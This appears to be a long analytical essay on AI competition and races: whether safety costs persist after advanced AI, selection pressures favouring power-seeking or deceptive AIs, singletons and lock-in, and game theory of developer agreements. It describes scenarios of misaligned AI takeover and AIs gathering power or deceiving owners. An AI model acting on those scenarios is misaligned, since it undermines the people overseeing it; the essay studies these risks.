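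Even if switching to a substitute brings a large gain, a limit may still be worthwhile when the substitute is less dangerous, as cruisers arguably were, or when the limit holds down one of two factors that multiply each other, as the launcher freeze did. If the substitute is as dangerous as the original, the limit should cover it too. Requiring a model to pass its tests before any use, including internal use, would close the gap in the second row. Where a rule requires human approval, inspectors could mix known dangerous requests in with the real ones and measure how many the reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with its testers.

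The list of substitutes can include only those that someone has thought of. A negotiator who drafted a limit on AI training in 2023 would probably have left out reasoning training, which became an important way to compete after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024.

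## Whether competition would still cost safety after the transition

Companies and governments look for new ways to compete because being ahead benefits them, and they neglect safety because it slows them down. Either reason could stop applying once advanced AI has arrived. Suppose the first AI systems to far exceed human ability do what their owners want, and the transition ends with several owners, perhaps two governments and three companies, and no winner.

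Competition could still reduce safety after the transition in two ways. Powers that would prefer to be careful might keep cutting corners because their rivals do, which is the same trap as before. Or they might stay careful and lose ground to careless rivals until those rivals control nearly everything. Anyone who thinks the problem ends with the transition has to rule out both.

### Why the trap might dissolve

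Carl Shulman, one of the authors of *Racing to the Precipice*, thinks existential catastrophes will quite likely become very rare within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He gave his reasons in September 2022, in a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, an essay that argues the risk will never fall to zero. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Time of perils* reproduces his list:

- Wealth and technology protect people from natural disasters.
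- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation stop biological threats.
- Countries that stay out of a nuclear war can survive the nuclear winter.
- Local production keeps supply chains small enough to regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space survive disasters elsewhere.
- Aligned AI blocks misaligned AI.
- Advanced technology makes stable policies possible, such as AI police that enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

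Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable arrangement, and he puts the chance of reaching a very safe one above 50%.

Most items on this list would make disasters easier to survive without reducing rivalry. A country that can grow food without sunlight could survive a nuclear war between two others, but those two might still fight. Only the reasons about aligned AI and stable policies bear directly on rivalry. The discussion under the essay explains how each might work. A rogue AI is dangerous today partly because it has so much room to grow, since the solar system could support trillions of AIs for every living person. Once aligned AIs had filled that room, a new rogue AI would be hopelessly outnumbered. Governments could also use AI systems they had built or inspected together to hold each other to treaties.

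One participant doubted that aligned AI could stop 99.9% of attacks, and guessed that misaligned AI alone might carry a 1% to 5% risk of extinction per century. The person who replied put the risk at about one in a million. The risk depends heavily on what happens after an attack gets through. One serious attempt a year, each with a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation, would add up to a risk of almost 10% a century. The risk could be far lower if defenders could contain an attack after it had succeeded locally.

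Rivals might also run out of new ways to gain an advantage. At *technological maturity*, nearly everything that physics allows has been invented, so nobody can get ahead by inventing something new. This argument assumes that such a limit exists and that all rivals reach it. In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that futurists often assume the limit exists, but he is not sure they are right. Even with identical technology, rivals could compete for energy and territory. Carlsmith also notes that competitors can't be ranked on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If three military strategies each beat one of the others, rivals could keep switching between them forever without inventing anything.

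Another argument that the trap would dissolve is that good values need not be a handicap. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers the idea that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something equivalent and gain about as much. In Carlsmith's illustration, someone who wants to maximise happiness competes with an AI that wants to maximise paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they eventually make with them. If people with human values started with 90% of the world's resources, they would expect to end up with about 90%.

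This requires aligned AI to be as capable as unaligned AI, and a competitor's values to affect only what it does with its winnings, not how it competes. Christiano describes the idea as an assumption made for the sake of argument, so it is better read as a set of conditions than as a prediction.

Finally, economic growth could shrink the share of output needed to act on good values. Suppose it takes a tenth of today's world output to give everybody a good life. If output grew a millionfold, the same spending would take one ten-millionth of it, and a power that spent this much would be hardly any weaker than one that refused. But this works only if the amount needed stays fixed. If being careful takes 10% of everything a power does, it still takes 10% however much the economy grows.

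### What competition would select

Those who expect the problem to return mostly reason from evolution. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, writes that natural selection occurs when competitors differ, pass on their differences and do better or worse because of them, even if nobody wants the result. He argues that companies and armed forces will keep choosing the AIs that serve them best in competition, and that this will favour AIs that deceive people and gather power.

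Nick Bostrom made an earlier version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined minds that could copy and edit themselves. Some would replace their faculties with more efficient modules until nothing conscious was left, and these might outcompete minds that still spent time enjoying themselves. He thought that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

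Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, extended the worry to whole countries and companies. The term "value erosion" comes from his *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020), and the forum entry *Value erosion* defines it as the spread, through competition, of forms of life that lock in bad values. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that when one group gains an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group. A value can therefore disappear because its holders give it up or because others displace them.

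Andrew Critch described how this might look in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, companies buy software that can manage their staff, and those that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, faster than regulators can follow. Some countries loosen their rules to attract these companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries loosen their rules too. Consumers get cheap goods and have few complaints. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers, but the outcome is the same. Critch concludes that fixing one company or one AI system might not be enough, because another would take over its role.

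In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. An institution that replaces people with AI gains an advantage, but it also has less reason to look after them.

| Account | What is selected | By what | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Minds that spend nothing on enjoyment or consciousness | Competition for resources among minds that can copy themselves | As fast as they can copy and edit themselves |
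| Dafoe | Countries, companies and AIs that give up values for an advantage | Economic and military pressure | No fixed speed |
| Critch | Faster production with fewer people in charge | Markets, and countries competing for business | Years in the slow stories, one or two years in the fastest |
| Hendrycks | AIs that are good at gaining power | Companies' and armed forces' choices of which AIs to use | One generation of AI at a time |
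| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that don't need people | The savings from replacing human workers | As fast as AI replaces people |
| Carlsmith | Values that favour growth for its own sake | Competition for resources, possibly across space | Over the very long term |

Some of these accounts fail if the first advanced AIs are safe. The companies in Critch's story run on AIs whose real objectives nobody understands. If those AIs served the shareholders, a fully automated company could be just as efficient and still stop before it used up the drinking water. His story therefore works after a successful transition only if later AIs are less safe than the first ones, or if shareholders themselves want growth at everybody else's expense. Kulveit and colleagues assume less, because their argument holds even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks.

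Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch treats as one. The first is a multipolar trap in the usual sense, a race that leaves every competitor worse off. For example, rivals might rush to colonise space and use up resources they would all rather have saved. All the rivals would welcome a way out, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help them agree on one.

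The other problem is a competitor that wants the race. His example is a "locust", an agent that values only growing and consuming as fast as possible. Suppose it could reach the next galaxy 1% sooner by burning the one it is in. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would refuse, because it needs the galaxy to make them. A locust has no reason to refuse, and no deal would persuade it to slow down, because speed is what it wants. This isn't strictly a trap, since the locust gives up nothing it values. So competition could still destroy what most people value even if the multipolar trap ended.

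Carlsmith admits that the locust is a convenient example. Real competitors may never be so extreme, and he thinks a world of locusts might have some value, because they would at least have to be intelligent. But any agent that begins to value growth for its own sake becomes a little more like a locust and may gain a little from the change.

### Whether safety still has a price

An AI can be easy to align and still be at a disadvantage because of what its owner wants it to do. It may refuse to lie, have to protect people who are slow and fragile, or spend time thinking about whether a plan is right. Carlsmith points out that solving the technical problem of alignment does not remove any of these disadvantages.

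Keeping control of an AI can also be a competitive disadvantage. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that an AI that lets its owner correct it would also have to respect its owner's mistakes, so it would lose to AIs that planned better than any human. Christiano answered that owners don't have to give detailed orders and could ask the AI to gather influence and make sure that they stay in charge of it. That removes most of the delay, but the owner then relies on the AI's judgement of what being in charge means. Christiano also conceded that some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

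Caring about what happens after a defeat can be a handicap too. Suppose two powers with the same weapons and equally obedient AIs want the same territory. Either can make a threat that has a 60% chance of winning it and a 40% chance of starting a war that destroys both. Each values winning at 10 and destruction at 0, so the threat is worth 6. If the rival wins, the careful power still gets 7, because it cares about people on both sides, while the ruthless power gets 0. The careful power therefore prefers giving way to making the threat, while the ruthless power prefers the threat, so the careful one ends up with less. In *Racing to the Precipice*, low enmity made a race safer. Here it also prevents a war, but the careful power gives up the territory.

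Researchers could test who is right by comparing the costs of careful and careless operators over several generations of AI that all pass the same alignment tests. If the difference shrinks towards a small fixed sum, the trap is ending. If it stays a steady percentage or grows, the trap remains. The evidence so far is mixed: human approval takes up a larger share of the time as agents get faster, but automatic checks have stayed cheap. It would be a bad sign if companies kept removing checks from well-aligned models, because they would then be treating a model's safety as another reason to stop monitoring it.

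### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

Shulman's list assumes that defence eventually beats attack, at least against germs and rogue AIs. If it does, a power can safely be somewhat slower than its rivals because they can't easily take what it has. If attack wins, falling slightly behind may be fatal, and every power has to keep racing however well it has solved alignment.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, so he estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident in defence. He says that if attack did have the advantage, locusts would be impossible to work with on arms control, because they would enjoy building the weapons.

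Being outnumbered also matters less to an attacker who needs very little. The same commenter mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached. If anyone could trigger it, trillions of aligned AIs would offer no protection unless they were watching every place where it could be triggered.

The number of rivals also matters. Another commenter, on *The discount rate is not zero*, noted that a cold war among twenty powers might need much heavier policing than one between two. Twenty powers make 190 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 0.01% chance a year of starting a catastrophic war, the risk over a century would be 1% for one pair and 85% for all 190. The pairs would not really be independent, and alliances would reduce the number that mattered, but a defence that is adequate for two powers may still be far too weak for twenty.

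Computer security will probably provide the earliest evidence. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into attacks before users had updated, which suggests that attackers have the advantage for now. Defence would be gaining if attacks by last year's models stopped working because this year's models had already repaired the software. In biology, the equivalent would be a detection system that caught an unfamiliar pathogen before it had spread beyond a few people. Neither result would help us much in predicting how a war in space would go, and we may have to guess about that until somebody is able to fight one.

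### Whether values survive in successors

AI police can enforce a treaty for billions of years only if they keep that goal. Computers can copy a file exactly and correct any errors, so an AI that only makes more of itself doesn't have to change. This supports the case for dissolution, because selection requires variation. But a power that wants to keep up also has to build better AIs, which aren't exact copies of the old ones. If each generation kept 99.9% of the previous generation's values, about 37% of the original values would remain after 1,000 generations.

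Random changes in values would not in themselves favour carelessness, but Carlsmith gives two reasons why changes might tend towards it. An agent that starts out wanting power for some purpose may come to want it for its own sake, and then compete harder. And agents that don't mind if their successors' values change don't have to use resources to prevent it, as others do. Preventing every change isn't attractive either, since people who have just solved alignment will presumably still have something to learn about what is good.

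*The discount rate is not zero* raises the related objection that an AI may be aligned at first and become misaligned later. Somebody would then have to keep watch for this for as long as such AIs existed, much as governments guard nuclear weapons.

An experiment could test part of this with small models. Each generation would train the next without human correction, and researchers would compare the tenth generation's choices with the first's. If the values stayed the same, or changed in no particular direction, that would favour dissolution. If the best-performing lines of models had also become the most inclined to acquire resources, that would favour recurrence. Ten generations of small models are weak evidence about thousands of generations of much stronger ones, but a clear drift within ten would be hard to dismiss.

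### Whether growth ends, and whether the danger ends with it

The share of resources that careful powers lose depends on how long everyone keeps growing. Suppose they start with 99% of all resources, and nobody takes what others already hold. If being careful lowers their growth rate by a fraction *t*, then by the time the careless powers have grown *G*-fold, the ratio of careless to careful resources has risen by a factor of *G* to the power *t*. In the table, *G* is a trillion, which is not absurd, because the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses.

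| Share of growth rate that careful powers give up | Their share of resources after the careless have grown a trillion-fold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 25% | 9% |
| 50% | 0.01% |

If growth eventually reaches a ceiling, a 1% disadvantage from safety hardly matters, but a 25% disadvantage is a disaster. If growth never stops, any disadvantage eventually leaves careful actors with almost nothing. So people who agree that safety puts careful actors at a disadvantage can still disagree about the outcome, because they disagree about whether growth will stop.

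A ceiling would also end *danger per step*, which comes from making something new, such as training a stronger AI that may turn out to be misaligned. *Danger per year*, which comes from living with what already exists, would continue. Gan's model of the takeoff period includes both.

Suppose 20 steps remain before technology reaches its limit, and each carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk from the steps is about 18%, whether they take ten years or a thousand, and they add no more risk once they are finished. Suppose existing systems also have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. That risk is only about 1% over ten years but 63% over a thousand, and it keeps growing after the last step.

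Another of Critch's stories shows how danger per year can persist without any further progress. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each promises to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and everybody dies. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in another people follow orders to retaliate based on false information from the system. The danger comes from the threats, so it remains even if neither country invents anything after the systems are in place and both AIs are perfectly aligned.

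The danger per year can change over time. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with a build-up of smaller AI-related harms that weaken institutions until a modest shock makes them collapse. If the harms accumulate faster than institutions recover, each year is more dangerous than the one before, even with the same technology. The better detection and AI policing on Shulman's list would instead lower the danger every year they were in use. But a competitor can save money by neglecting these defences, and it has a reason to do so if others share the benefit of what it spends on them.

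Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. Their basic designs are decades old, and the governments that own them know how to build safer arrangements, yet some still keep missiles ready to launch at short notice. Rivals would provide evidence for recurrence if they still kept their AI systems on alert, or still let them act unchecked to save a few seconds, after the systems had stopped improving. Shulman's prediction would look much more plausible if rivals instead used the pause in progress to add checks and stand their forces down without being forced to.

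## Whether a single winner would end the race

If rivalry between several powers would keep reducing safety after the transition, one remedy is to have only one power. A developer that nobody can overtake has no reason to cut its testing short. The single power could be Alexander's "gardener", a superintelligent AI that ends competition on humanity's behalf, or a government or company too far ahead for anyone to challenge.

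### What counts as a single winner

A singleton has one agency at the top that can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and has effective control over such things as taxes and territory (Bostrom, 2005, *What is a Singleton?*).

A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few rules and otherwise left people alone. Even a moral code could be one, if its followers favoured each other so much that everybody else had a reason to adopt it. Bostrom had already explained in a 1998 mailing-list message that a singleton could contain many independent minds. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race or a wasteful rush to colonise space.

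Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, nation states and international organisations. This trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because each of those units developed among rivals and a singleton would have no rivals.

For the race to stay over, the winner has to keep doing four things:

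- detect any new project that could become a rival
- stop that project in time
- prevent its own factions, agencies and AIs from fighting over control
- pass power on without a contest

Suppose each of these four conditions has a 1% chance of failing in any decade. The chance that all four hold is then about 67% over a century and about 2% over a thousand years. Even a low failure rate will not end the race for good unless it keeps falling.

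Rival projects get harder to detect as AI gets cheaper to build. If the cost of building a given system falls threefold a year, a system that costs $1 billion today will cost about $50,000 in nine years, and the winner will have to watch small offices as well as data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The winner might not need to find every project, though. If its own AI keeps improving, a newcomer that reaches the level the winner had a decade earlier is a serious threat only where attack is much easier than defence.

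Forethought's note *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a winner might gain the power to stop everyone else. The first project to build AGI (human-level general AI) decides whom its AIs obey, by default its own governing board. If those AIs quickly improve themselves to superintelligence, the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and sabotage rival projects. This is more likely if AI improves very fast, keeps improving for a long time and depends little on outside suppliers. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government could seize it first. Other countries could also threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until the leading country shared its model.

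The winner must also be willing to use its lead. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb the Soviet Union, as the blogger Sean Goedecke recalls in an essay on AI and Moloch, but the American government never did. Few people would now call that restraint a mistake, but because of it, the four-year lead only paused the race.

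### How AI could keep an institution's goals stable

Past regimes lost power partly because their leaders died, their heirs disagreed or their soldiers refused to shoot. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how AI could remove all three causes. According to *What is lock-in?*, Riedel had earlier reasoned that if an AGI singleton has values that don't change over time, those values are locked in.

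The institution first has to record its goals without losing detail, which exact copying and error correction make possible. The record could be much richer than a written constitution and might include a detailed emulation of somebody's brain, which later AIs could consult about unforeseen cases.

It then needs AIs that competently pursue those goals. Human officials can change their minds, and their successors may disagree with them, but an institution run by AIs can restart them from the original copies if they begin to drift from those goals. It can also have several copies check each important decision.

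Finally, the institution has to survive. It can keep copies of itself in many places so that no single disaster destroys them all. Since AIs and robots do its work, it doesn't depend on the cooperation of human workers or soldiers. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

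Copying helps so much because independent accidents rarely happen at the same time. Suppose the institution keeps 20 copies of its goals, each copy has a 1% chance of being lost in any year, and the institution replaces the lost ones every year. The chance of losing all 20 in the same year is 1 in 10⁴⁰, which is negligible even over a trillion years. But any mistake in the original will also be in every copy.

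The argument also eases the worry that values will fade as each generation of AI builds the next. A singleton has no rivals to keep up with, so it could stop at a design it trusts and compare every AI with the original instead of with its predecessor.

The conditions are demanding. Somebody has to build AGI and find a way to make it faithful to the chosen goals, and the institution has to invest enough in its own stability. An outside force, such as an alien civilisation, could still stop it. The claims are mainly about what would be feasible, and much less about what people are likely to do. The longest time spans also assume an institution that already has most of the world's power behind it, so the argument covers how a winner could keep its position but leaves out how anyone would reach it.

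Holden Karnofsky's argument that this may be the most important century in history relies on lock-in. He named lock-in as a weak point in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, and he had no in-depth technical report to support it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of what he lacked, although nobody can test a prediction about the next million years.

### What the prize does to the race before it

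The prospect of winning everything gives each competitor more reason to hurry. If the winner took control of nearly everything, raising the prize in Gan's model from 50% to 90% of the total value at stake, the racing labs' hurdle for a month's delay would rise from about 8.3% to about 14%.

Countries that expect to lose might also attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt this: politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang concluded in a 2025 study, summarised in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026),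 that any state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage, including attacks on data centres. According to InfoCom, Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others warned in an autumn 2026 paper that even the prospect of a decisive advantage could cause an international conflict.

Those who favour racing reply that a large lead lets the leader be cautious. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to make AI safe. *Racing to the Precipice* agrees that a larger lead allows the leader to be more careful. Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on China not attacking first and on the American government still caring about safety once it is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts both conditions.

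Forethought suggests calming the losers by giving them large benefits from AGI and credible assurances about their sovereignty. The benefits could start early, but the assurances are harder to provide because nobody will be able to enforce them by the time they matter.

Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how many later races it would prevent. Suppose a race for total control has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe and otherwise ends all further competition, while an ordinary race has a 10% chance of catastrophe but keeps recurring. Five ordinary races carry a combined risk of about 41%, so the race for control is safer only if it replaces at least five of them. If there is also a one-in-four chance that the winner is a tyrant, and we count that as a catastrophe, it has to replace at least eight.

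### Mistakes, factions and distant settlements

When a country adopts a ruinous economic system today, its competitors overtake it, some of its people leave, and reformers can point to a neighbour that does better. Bostrom notes that people under a bad singleton would have none of these protections. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it. That would help people discover mistakes, but the more independent those societies are, the more easily one could become a rival to the singleton.

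Even if one side wins, competition may continue within it. Goedecke points out that dictators always rely on an inner circle of generals and cronies. He also expects a powerful AI to run as thousands of copies, because hardware limits the size of a model but makes it easy to run many at once. If the copies have their own interests, they can fall into traps as people do. During the Hugging Face break-in, one of OpenAI's agents reasoned that helping another agent would not benefit its own task, but that the group might produce something useful if the other agent had more time. The agent cooperated, but only for the sake of its own task. Goedecke sees two exceptions, a world with only one powerful agent and a model whose copies all regard themselves as the same being. He thinks AI companies are building neither.

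That is probably too strict. Copies that want the same outcome for the world have nothing to compete over, even if they regard themselves as separate. A singleton can also tolerate internal rivalry if the rivals can't gain from being careless. For example, two teams inside one project might race each other, but their director can order both to test for another three months, and no one has that authority over two independent companies. The director could still fail to stop the race if a faction were strong enough to ignore the order.

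Distance makes such factions more likely. Bostrom doesn't count a world government as a singleton if independent space colonies are within reach of Earth. An order to the nearest star would take more than four years to arrive, and one sent across the galaxy would take about 100,000. A settlement could arm itself long before anyone at home knew. One counterargument, based on lock-in, is that the settlers' AIs would have the same goals and error checks, and so wouldn't need orders. But this has to work on every ship, and the home government would learn of a failure years late. Settlements too far apart to ever affect each other aren't a problem, because they can't compete.

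### When the winner is the catastrophe

A single winner could cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. It could be a dictator whose AIs never rebel and whose regime never ends, or a well-meaning winner who locks in a moral mistake. The technology that would make a good singleton safe to rely on would also make a bad one impossible to remove. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case for worrying about a single project, still grants that centralising might be the best option available, because many separate developers may find it harder to keep safety standards high.

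To reduce this danger, Forethought would put the first AGI project under a coalition of democratic governments, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The agreement would expire after a set number of years and the members would negotiate a new one, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. Otherwise, countries could compete to outvote each other by using AGI to multiply their populations, for instance with digital citizens.

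This plan's expiry date gives people a chance to correct a bad arrangement, but it also gives every member a reason to be as strong as possible when the negotiations reopen, so the race has not completely ended if others can replace the winner. If nobody can replace it, the winner has to get everything important right the first time.

Forethought defends leaving most countries out by arguing that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies representation by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. But the second step would add far more people, and leaving them out would require them to trust a government in which they had no vote.

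### One project for a country or an alliance

Governments could try to choose the winner in advance by merging their developers into one project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. An executive order of November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but left the AI companies separate.

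By the autumn of 2026 people were debating outright nationalisation. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every technological revolution brings similar demands for central control. Amodei and Altman both want more state involvement, but neither mentions nationalisation, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026). Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, suspects that the two men's companies want the state to take on their legal liabilities and steady their finances.

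Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes the most careful comparison of one project with several.

| Issue | How one Western project might help | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western companies | It would have no Western competitors | Regulation could limit the race anyway, and companies would stop competing on safety |
| Racing with China | Pooled computing power might lengthen the American lead, leaving more time for caution | China might pool its own, and bureaucracy might slow the American project |
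| Theft of models | It would have fewer systems to guard and more government help | A bigger prize would attract more serious attacks |
| Concentration of power | A good design could include checks and balances | Fewer outsiders could expose a coup, and the project could abandon the checks later |

Forethought's best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the last row, but it is very unsure. One way to limit the project's power would be to let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But the project would allow this by choice, whereas separate companies have to sell their best models to survive.

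Forethought's later note on world government favours a government-led, multilateral project, but only on the assumption that the first project will end up ruling the world. The choice between this advice and the case for several projects therefore depends on whether a single winner can be avoided. Several projects look safer if it can, but otherwise the important thing is who governs the winning project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* drafts a treaty for such a project.

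The AI Futures Project tries to avoid a single winner. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that its Plan A, published in July 2026, would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year, partly to prevent a concentration of power. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that the plan treats even a temporary monopoly on superintelligence as unacceptable and would let many companies and countries catch up. Alexander presented the plan warmly in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He may still hope for a gardener eventually, but he evidently doesn't want the job to go to whoever is ahead when the race speeds up.

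### A checklist for a would-be winner

| Test | A winner that pauses the race | A winner that ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Watches the large data centres it knows about | Can still find a dangerous project that costs a thousandth as much |
| Stopping rivals | Relies on its current lead | Is able and willing to stop a rival, without a war that could destroy both |
| Factions | Has agencies or AIs that could build up forces of their own | Lets no faction gain control by being careless |
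| Succession | Depends on one leader, or on a deal that will expire | Has rules for succession that the losing side can't overturn |
| Distance | Controls only the settlements it can reach quickly | Can rely on remote settlements without sending orders |
| Correction | Leaves rivals or voters able to replace it | Lets people correct its mistakes without reopening the contest |

If a winner passed the first five tests but failed the last, the race would be over, but people could not undo a bad result. No AI company is currently close to passing even the first two, because its rivals are only months behind and its government could take it over.

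## Whether agreements can hold as competitors and technologies change

If no single winner is likely to end the race, ending it depends on several competitors keeping to a common rule. In the one-round game with payoffs of 8, 5, 4 and 1, each lab does better by being fast, so a promise to be careful gives its rival little assurance. Repeated play can make the promise more credible, because a lab that breaks the rule in one round may lose its rival's cooperation in later ones.

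### How future rounds support a rule

Suppose two labs play the game repeatedly. Both are careful until one breaks the agreement, and after that both are fast permanently. Each lab multiplies next round's payoff by a weight d between 0 and 1, the payoff after that by d², and so on. The weight is low if the lab is impatient or thinks the game may end soon.

A lab that keeps the agreement gets 5 in every round, which is worth 5/(1 − d) in total. A lab that breaks it gets 8 once and 4 in every later round, which is worth 8 + 4d/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good when

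5/(1 − d) ≥ 8 + 4d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 5 ≥ 8 − 4d, so

d ≥ (8 − 5)/(8 − 4) = 0.75.

Compared with racing, which yields 4 a round, the agreement yields 1 more every round, while a breach yields 4 more, but only once. The agreement therefore has to last long enough for its gains to add up to 4 and match the gain from a breach.

Even when d is high enough, both labs racing forever is still an equilibrium, so the labs must also reach an agreement. With more than two labs, whether the agreement holds depends on the lab with the lowest d. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for more general payoffs, the threat of racing later can keep firms pacing now.

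The threat of punishment only works if there is a later round in which to carry it out. If both labs know which round is the last, neither can punish a breach in it, so both will be fast. They then have nothing to lose by being fast in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A race that recurs between the same rivals is therefore easier to restrain than one with a known end. But the agreement can fail if a later round introduces something it doesn't cover.

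### What entrants and hidden breaches do to it

Suppose that after each round there is a chance q that an entrant or a new technology ends the agreement for good. The agreement's extra 1 in the next round is then worth only d(1 − q), the one after that d²(1 − q)², and so on. Together with this round's 1, they add up to 1/(1 − d(1 − q)). The agreement holds if this is at least 4, the gain from a breach, which means

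d(1 − q) ≥ 0.75.

At d = 0.9, 1 − q must be at least 0.75/0.9, or five sixths, so the agreement fails once q exceeds one in six. It fails before any entrant has arrived, because a lab that expects it to collapse soon has little to lose by breaking it first. If a round is a year, a q of one in six means a disruption every six years on average. Recent disruptions in AI have been more frequent. OpenAI's first reasoning model appeared in 2024, and in 2025 DeepSeek came close to the frontier and xAI reached it.

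Secrecy has a similar effect. If a breach stays hidden for L rounds, the cheat gains 4 in each of them, which is worth 4(1 − d^L)/(1 − d). With q at zero, keeping the agreement is worth 1/(1 − d), so it holds when 4(1 − d^L) ≤ 1, or

d^L ≥ 0.75.

If L is 2, d must be at least √0.75, or about 0.87. When both problems are present, the condition is (d(1 − q))^L ≥ 0.75, assuming a disruption also ends a hidden cheat's advantage.

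| Rounds a breach stays hidden | Lowest d if nothing disrupts the agreement | Highest q the agreement survives at d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 0.91 | None |

These results depend on a disrupted agreement ending for good. If the labs could instead write a new one after a single round of racing, the extra gains at d = 0.9 would add up to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, even if a disruption ended every agreement after one round. That is more than 4, so renegotiating quickly can matter more than preventing disruptions.

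The labs can't be as forgiving to one that cheats. With d at 0.9 and no disruptions, keeping the agreement is worth 10 more than racing. A lab that cheated and could return after one round of racing would get 4 + 0.81 × 10 = 12.1, so it would do better by cheating. To deter cheating, the others would have to keep racing for at least four rounds before letting the cheat back in.

A penalty makes the agreement less dependent on the future. With a fine of 1, the gain from a breach is 3 instead of 4, and at d = 0.9 the agreement survives a q of up to 26%. If the fine is more than 3, being careful is better in a single round whatever the rival does, and q no longer matters as long as entrants are subject to the fine too.

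An agreement between AI developers therefore needs four things:

- verification that finds a breach quickly
- terms that bind entrants or bring them in
- thresholds that the parties revise as costs fall
- a penalty that makes a breach unprofitable

The thresholds need frequent revision. If the computing power needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold a year, a rule that covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations has to extend to runs above about 10²⁴ four years later to keep covering that capability. The parties also have to revise which things they limit, as the naval and missile treaties showed.

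### Two voluntary agreements

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

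Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD came to the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

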